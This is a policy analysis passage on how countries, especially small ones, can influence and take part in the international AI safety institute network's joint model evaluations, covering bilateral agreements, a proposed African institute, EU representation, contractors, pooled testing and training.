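1. The members that lead the joint exercises decide how to score and analyse the results.
2. The Network's guidance draws mainly on methods that some members had already developed.
3. A country can offer the others a tested method only if it has done research of its own.
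4. Therefore, a country needs research of its own to influence the methods.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues give good evidence for the first premise. They compiled 29 records of what each member did in each of the three joint exercises, using the public reports. Three researchers coded every case separately, then discussed their disagreements. They distinguished members that set the rules (what counts as harm, how to score it and how to analyse the results) from members that supplied tasks, data or languages under rules set by others.

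In every exercise, the leaders also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the multilingual exercise, participants discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the instructions for graders, built the tool that calculated the scores and led the analysis. At most four of the ten members have led an exercise: the United States, Britain, Singapore and, by some accounts, Japan.

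Kenya's fraud tasks show the difference between the two kinds of influence. They brought risks that mattered to Kenyans into an international exercise, but Singapore ran the tasks, and the scoring used the leaders' instruments. The people best placed to notice the judge models' mistakes in Swahili therefore had little control over those models.

NAAIMES, the guidance that the Network completed in 2026, supports the second premise. It says it builds most notably on the American guide, NIST AI 800-2. It refers readers to UK AISI's work for more detail on getting the best performance from a model, and recommends a "starter kit" from Singapore's media and technology regulator for testing finished applications. It also recommends two software frameworks, one British and one Singaporean. Apart from a footnote on the EU's code of practice, the government sources it relies on come almost entirely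 from these three countries.

NIST also says that the consensus reached in San Diego "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft guide, and that CAISI will go on advocating for US interests in the Network. NIST has a reason to exaggerate its own importance, but the published guidance largely supports its claim about the consensus. The United States missed the third joint exercise but still provided the main foundation for the guidance, because it had written down a method that the others could use.

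None of this proves that research gave the institutes their influence. The American and British institutes might have led the exercises even with weaker research, because both started early and the British one has far more money than any other. Singapore is a more useful example for a small country. It chose a subject that the larger institutes had covered less, built software for it and offered to run the tests for everyone. But Singapore is rich, so its success doesn't show that a poor country could do the same.

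Money and computing power don't guarantee influence over how tests are designed, either. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues give the EU AI Office as an example of a member that ran tests others had designed. They found no record that Canada ran a model in any of the exercises, yet its institute wrote one of the papers on open questions that accompanied the Seoul meeting. A member can apparently influence the discussion by publishing a good argument, even if it doesn't run the models itself.

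The third premise is too strong if it covers every kind of influence. France contributed 13 fraud tasks to the 2025 exercise by proposing an existing public dataset, while Kenya wrote 10 tasks from scratch. Choosing a good dataset takes judgment, but a country doesn't need a research programme to do it. Membership itself also gives a country some influence over the organisation. According to the head of South Korea's institute, opposition from some members, whom he didn't identify, blocked a proposal to rename the Network in July 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The Network was renamed five months later, so the opponents only delayed the change.

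Kenya's limited influence may instead result from how the members divide the work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that extra resources wouldn't solve this if the leaders still controlled the priorities and the scoring. They propose that every participant lead at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. Under that rule, Kenya could decide how to grade Swahili fraud tasks in the next exercise without first funding a research programme. It would still need people who could defend their scoring rule to nine other members.

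The records don't establish how much of the division of work was voluntary. Public reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', and Kenya and Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to interview participants about how the members negotiated their roles.

A country can influence the content of a joint test by supplying good tasks. But to change how the members score tests or what they recommend to others, it will usually need some original research of its own, though this could be a single project on a question that the larger institutes have neglected.

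NAAIMES leaves two such questions open: whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps evaluators with few resources should do first. The French institute has already written about priorities, but a small institute could do useful work on cheaper tests because it has few resources itself. It could run a 500-question benchmark on several open-weight models, then check how often a random subset of 50 questions would have changed the ranking.

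As a first estimate, if one model's true score is 70%, another's is 60%, and their answers are independent, the weaker model will come out level or ahead in about one in 2,000 tests of 500 questions, but in about one in six tests of 50 questions. Real models often fail on the same questions, which should make the shorter test more reliable than this. Finding out how much more reliable would require trying it on actual models, and the answer would be useful to every member with a limited budget.

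A project like this needs two or three people and a modest amount of computing, and the institute could begin it after joining. It might not lead to more influence, since the larger members could ignore the result. A full programme carries the same risk and costs much more. It doesn't guarantee access to models either. UK AISI lost access to one in 2026 despite having the best-funded programme.

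## Participation through shared or borrowed capacity

A government that can't afford a full institute could learn from another country's testers, share an institute with its neighbours, take part through a regional body, hire evaluators or divide the work with countries in a similar position. All of these could give it useful results, but only some would leave it with its own people who can test a model.

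### Agreements between two institutes

British and Australian ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Their institutes will share information about what frontier models can do, including how attackers and defenders could use them, and work together on good evaluation practice. The agreement doesn't yet commit either side to exchanging staff. It will only "open the door" to exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

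Canada and South Korea announced a similar agreement on 8 July. Their institutes will exchange information on risks, tools, methods and evaluations, and consult each other regularly. They also plan to share expertise on the risks of AI-generated content. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) mentions no staff exchanges. Shamir and Khullar (2025) report in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that an earlier British-Canadian agreement included a partnership between the two countries' institutes.

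Such agreements are cheap to sign, and neither of the 2026 announcements gives a budget. They mainly require staff time, which is harder for a small institute to spare. An institute with five employees loses a fifth of its staff if it sends one to London for six months, while one absence would make little difference to UK AISI. A small country should therefore ask its partner to send someone in return, or to pay for a temporary replacement.

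Neither 2026 announcement promises access to models, so a junior partner might learn what UK AISI found but be unable to repeat the test.

All three agreements also link countries that already belong to the Network and have their own institutes, so the agreements are weak evidence that Britain or Canada would offer the same to a government with nobody to receive the information. Such a government would probably first have to appoint two or three people and propose a specific project, such as regrading a test in its own language.

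### A shared institute for Africa

Segun and colleagues propose an AI safety institute for the whole of Africa. It would test AI models developed there, study regional risks and suggest policies. It would work through a network of researchers in different countries, with universities and civil society groups as partners. Local teams could deal with particular problems, such as misinformation, and the institute would help national regulators build their own skills.

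Few African countries could build such an institute alone. Segun and colleagues cite the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found some activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Only Kenya had evidence of government policies, government action and work by outside groups. The index's data collection ended in November 2023, so these figures probably miss some recent work.

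Computing is also scarce in Africa, which hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. Segun and colleagues expect this to limit complex automated evaluations. They want the institute to seek access to advanced computing, but they don't name a supplier or estimate how much computing the institute would need. They propose seeking money from governments, companies and nonprofits. When they published the proposal in August 2025, it had no budget, host country or timetable.

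A shared institute would be most useful for testing in many languages. The same plan calls for sets of test tasks in more than 25 African languages. In the Network's third joint exercise, two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language, which left 312 results to grade in each language. If a grader needs ten minutes per result, one language takes 52 hours. Twenty-five languages would take 1,300 hours, or about 160 working days, plus the time to translate the tasks and the simulated tools. A single country could perhaps pay for that work but would struggle to find speakers of all 25 languages. A continental institute could find them through its partner universities.

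The institute wouldn't automatically have a seat in the Network. Kenya is the only African member, and its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, has represented it there. Malawi gets no vote through Kenya, and nothing suggests that Thigo speaks for the rest of the continent. The institute also couldn't order a company to change a model, so each government would still need a regulator to act on its findings. If AI developers helped pay for the institute, it would need rules to stop them from influencing tests of their own products.

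Segun and colleagues also propose an annual African Union forum on AI safety, open to all 55 member states and with an initial mandate of at least ten years. Member states would use it, among other things, to negotiate jointly with technology companies. A developer can ignore a request for access from one small country, but it has more reason to answer a forum that represents more than a billion potential customers. This advantage depends on the governments agreeing on what to ask for.

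### Representation through the European Union

The EU is the only regional body in the Network. Every EU country except France takes part only through the European Commission's AI Office, which has already helped to run joint tests. A small EU country therefore doesn't need to build its own institute to take part.

However, the AI Office may not run the tests a particular country wants. The two joint exercises in 2025 that compared safeguards across languages covered English and French but none of the EU's other 22 official languages, so neither directly showed whether a chatbot would refuse harmful requests in Polish. A Polish ministry that wanted to know could offer the AI Office tasks and graders for the next exercise at little cost, but the Network's members would still have to agree to add Polish.

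Representation also does little to train national staff, because the AI Office's evaluators get most of the practice. Germany has created an evaluation body even though the EU represents it, perhaps because its government wanted people who could answer its own questions.

Countries elsewhere can't easily copy this arrangement, because the AI Office has its own technical staff as well as legal powers. The African Union would need at least its own technical staff before it could do similar work.

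Norway can't rely on the EU's seat either, because it is not in the EU. Its prime minister helped launch an international call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, but three weeks later his government was still drafting an AI safety strategy, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). Norway can afford a small testing team, but until it has one, an agreement with another institute or a contract would probably be its quickest way to take part in technical work.

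### Contracts with independent evaluators

A government can pay a company, university or nonprofit to test a model. Australia's work in the 2025 joint exercises is the closest example, because its department used researchers from five organisations, including private ones. It is unclear what the department paid them or whether all five worked under contract.

A contract is cheaper than a permanent team if the government needs only a few evaluations. Suppose one evaluation takes three people two months, and a contractor charges twice what the government pays its own staff. Each evaluation then costs as much as 12 person-months of government work. A permanent team of three supplies 36 person-months a year, so the contractor is cheaper for one or two evaluations a year and costs the same for three. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the cost of the official who has to decide what to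 test and check the results.

The contract should entitle the government to the transcripts, the code and the exact settings. Otherwise the government can't check the score, and the next contractor has to start again. The government should also ask for one of its own employees to work on the test, so that some of the knowledge stays when the contract ends.

A contractor, like a government, needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Developers have begun to arrange outside evaluations themselves. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a few days earlier that companies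 give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

A small government that hired a firm with this kind of access would get experienced testers, but not automatically what they had learned inside the AI company. The firm might also earn far more from that company than from the government, which would give it a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Bidders should therefore have to disclose what AI companies pay them.

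### Pooled work among middle powers

The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said on 28 April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. UK AISI had evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier that month and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from that work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also said that working with middle powers would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

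Kendall named no budget, shared staff or joint tests. Her only concrete promise was to publish best practice in July, which the Network's members did together. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham again spoke of the expertise UK AISI could offer, according to the UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). So far, this is closer to an offer of advice than a plan to pool evaluation.

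In March 2025, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, described the potential for a British and European "AI risk management bloc". UK AISI has no legal power over developers, but if it found a serious flaw in a model, the European Commission could do its own evaluation and then require the developer to act.

Smaller countries could pool their testing more simply by dividing up the attempts. Six countries could split the 84-attempt comparison of two models on a simulated network attack, each running 14 attempts for about $12,000–15,000. Each country should test each model seven times, because if three countries tested only the first model and three only the second, a difference in their equipment could look like a difference between the models.

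The saving applies only to computing, because each country would still need an engineer who could reproduce the agreed settings. One country would also have to combine the results and investigate any inconsistencies.

Pooling would be much harder for closed models. At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A country outside the G7, such as Kenya, would first have to find out whether it could qualify. The developer or the US government could also forbid a pool member with access from sharing a model or its test results with the other members.

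The signatories of the Paris Call in November also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, ABC Color reports. The mechanism is part of their plans to share information about serious incidents, so it may have little to do with evaluation, though countries could eventually use it to organise pooled tests.

### The leaders' statement of September 2026

The September call that Norway helped to launch asks for all regions to have access to evaluation. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published it on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The original text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

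- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that "countries across all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
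- UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models reach certain levels of capability.

The second request could mean two things. A wealthy country could claim to have met it by sending Moldova a reliable test report, which would give Moldova evaluation results but not the ability to run evaluations itself. Or it could train Moldovan evaluators and pay for their computing. The statement provides no money and sets no deadline for either. It also isn't binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

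There were 22 signatures at the launch, from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* counts 22 states.

Five of the Network's ten members were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five members, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were not, and neither was China. OpenAI has agreements with four institutes, all from countries that didn't sign. This may be a coincidence, but those countries have less need for a text that asks companies to give evaluators access. They are also among the countries best able to help others, so the promise of evaluation for all regions is weaker without them.

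A government that didn't sign the September statement did not necessarily oppose the idea. France launched the Paris Call seven weeks later with similar language on independent evaluation, and five of the six countries confirmed to have signed it had also signed the earlier statement. Other leaders can still sign the September statement.

The two leaders who started it had different ideas about what should come next. Stubb preferred a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency but wanted to keep other options open, partly so that nobody would reject the plan just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up, because they are more focused than the UN. The choice matters to countries that need help with testing, because most countries don't belong to the G7 or the G20 and would have no vote there.

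### Training programmes

A training programme could deliver the promised "scientific capacity" by preparing people to do the work. Segun and colleagues recommend free online courses, lessons in schools and universities, and training for practitioners and policymakers. Much of this is meant to help the public understand AI and recognise misinformation. It might encourage more students to enter the field, but a free course won't by itself prepare someone to run an evaluation.

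Evaluators need practice with someone who can point out their mistakes. A group of trainees could use Inspect to repeat a published test on an open-weight model, then compare their logs with those of the institute that first ran it. If their score differed by six points, they would have to find the setting that caused the difference. They could then regrade answers in their own language and finally design a small test. The equipment would be cheap, and most of the cost would be the trainer's time.

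Kenya's growing role in the joint exercises suggests that people can learn this way, though Kenyan staff may already have had some of these skills. A funder should judge a programme by whether, a year later, its graduates can run a test without help and still work for the public institution that sent them, rather than by the number of certificates it issues.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said of the September statement that practical work must back up international cooperation. Singapore's institute has already run tests for other members and is well placed to do some of that work.

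### Dependence, delay and lost staff

A country that borrows another's access to models can lose it through a decision unrelated to either country. Anthropic left UK AISI out of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and any country that relied on the institute for early results would have lost them too.

A second partner may not help much if both partners depend on the same government for access. Suppose two partner institutes each have a 20% chance of losing access in a given year. If their losses were unrelated, the chance of both losing it would be 4%. But if both need permission from the US government, one decision could exclude them together, and the chance of losing both would be close to 20%.

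A country can borrow skills more safely than access to models. An employee who learned to find errors in transcripts at UK AISI keeps that skill even if Anthropic stops sending models to London, and the employee's country can apply it to open-weight models and products already on sale. The country should therefore ask its partners for training and code first, and treat early results from closed models as a bonus.

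The other common objection is that international agreements take too long. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September statement, arguing that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws instead, including those against hacking, with large fines or even prison sentences for company heads.

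The British timetable supports his concern about speed. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a compact for AI that includes independent verification as a principle, but G20 leaders don't meet until November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admitted the world couldn't wait that long to act.

Spielkamp's remedy would do little for a small country. The EU and the United States have the laws and market power to punish a large developer, but Kenya and Moldova mostly don't. Enforcement also needs evidence, which testers can help provide. Starting with fewer countries is a better answer to delay. Two institutes can sign an agreement without waiting for the UN, and the Network finished three joint exercises in about nine months without a treaty.

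Shared capacity could also take skilled people away from the countries that most need them. A Kenyan evaluator who spends six months in London may get a job offer there, at a salary her government can't match. Segun and colleagues observe that universities, civil society groups and experts living abroad already do much of the AI safety work for Africa. They don't establish why those experts left or whether cooperation with foreign institutes contributed.

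Small teams are fragile even without foreign recruiters. If each of three employees has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is about 49%. A regional institute could add to the problem by hiring the best people from the ministries it is supposed to help, and most of its jobs might end up in the host country.

Governments can reduce these losses by guaranteeing a post and a promotion to anyone who returns from an exchange, keeping visits short, or having the foreign expert travel instead. A regional institute can let its researchers stay in their own countries, which would suit the network that Segun and colleagues describe. It could also employ Africans living abroad who want to help but don't plan to move back. Some people will still leave, so at least two people should know how to run each test.

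### Choosing a route

A country's choice of route should depend on what it wants to do in the Network. The table matches each activity described earlier with the route that seems most suitable.

| Activity | Most suitable route | What the country must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Attending and voting | The EU for its member states, though without a vote of their own; a country elsewhere needs its own seat | An official who can follow a technical discussion |
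| Receiving results | An agreement with another institute | Two or three people who can judge a report, and legal protection for confidential files |
| Supplying test material | A regional institute or a partnership with a Network member | Speakers of the language and specialists in local risks |
| Running agreed tests on public models | A pool of similar countries, or a contractor for the first few tests | An engineer and a share of the computing costs |
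| Testing unreleased models | A joint project with an institute that already has access | The developer's permission and strong security |
| Checking another member's findings | A small national team, with a contractor if necessary | Staff who did not work on the original test |

Testing unreleased models is the hardest activity to do with borrowed capacity, because the developer and the American government may both have to approve the extra partner. Supplying test material is probably the easiest. A university department can write and grade tasks in its own language, and this work is useful to institutes with far more money.

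A country needs the most independence when it checks others' findings. If UK AISI trained the country's staff, supplied their software and ran the original test, the staff might repeat UK AISI's mistakes. Even a country that borrows everything else should therefore employ a few people of its own and let them choose some of the tests they run.
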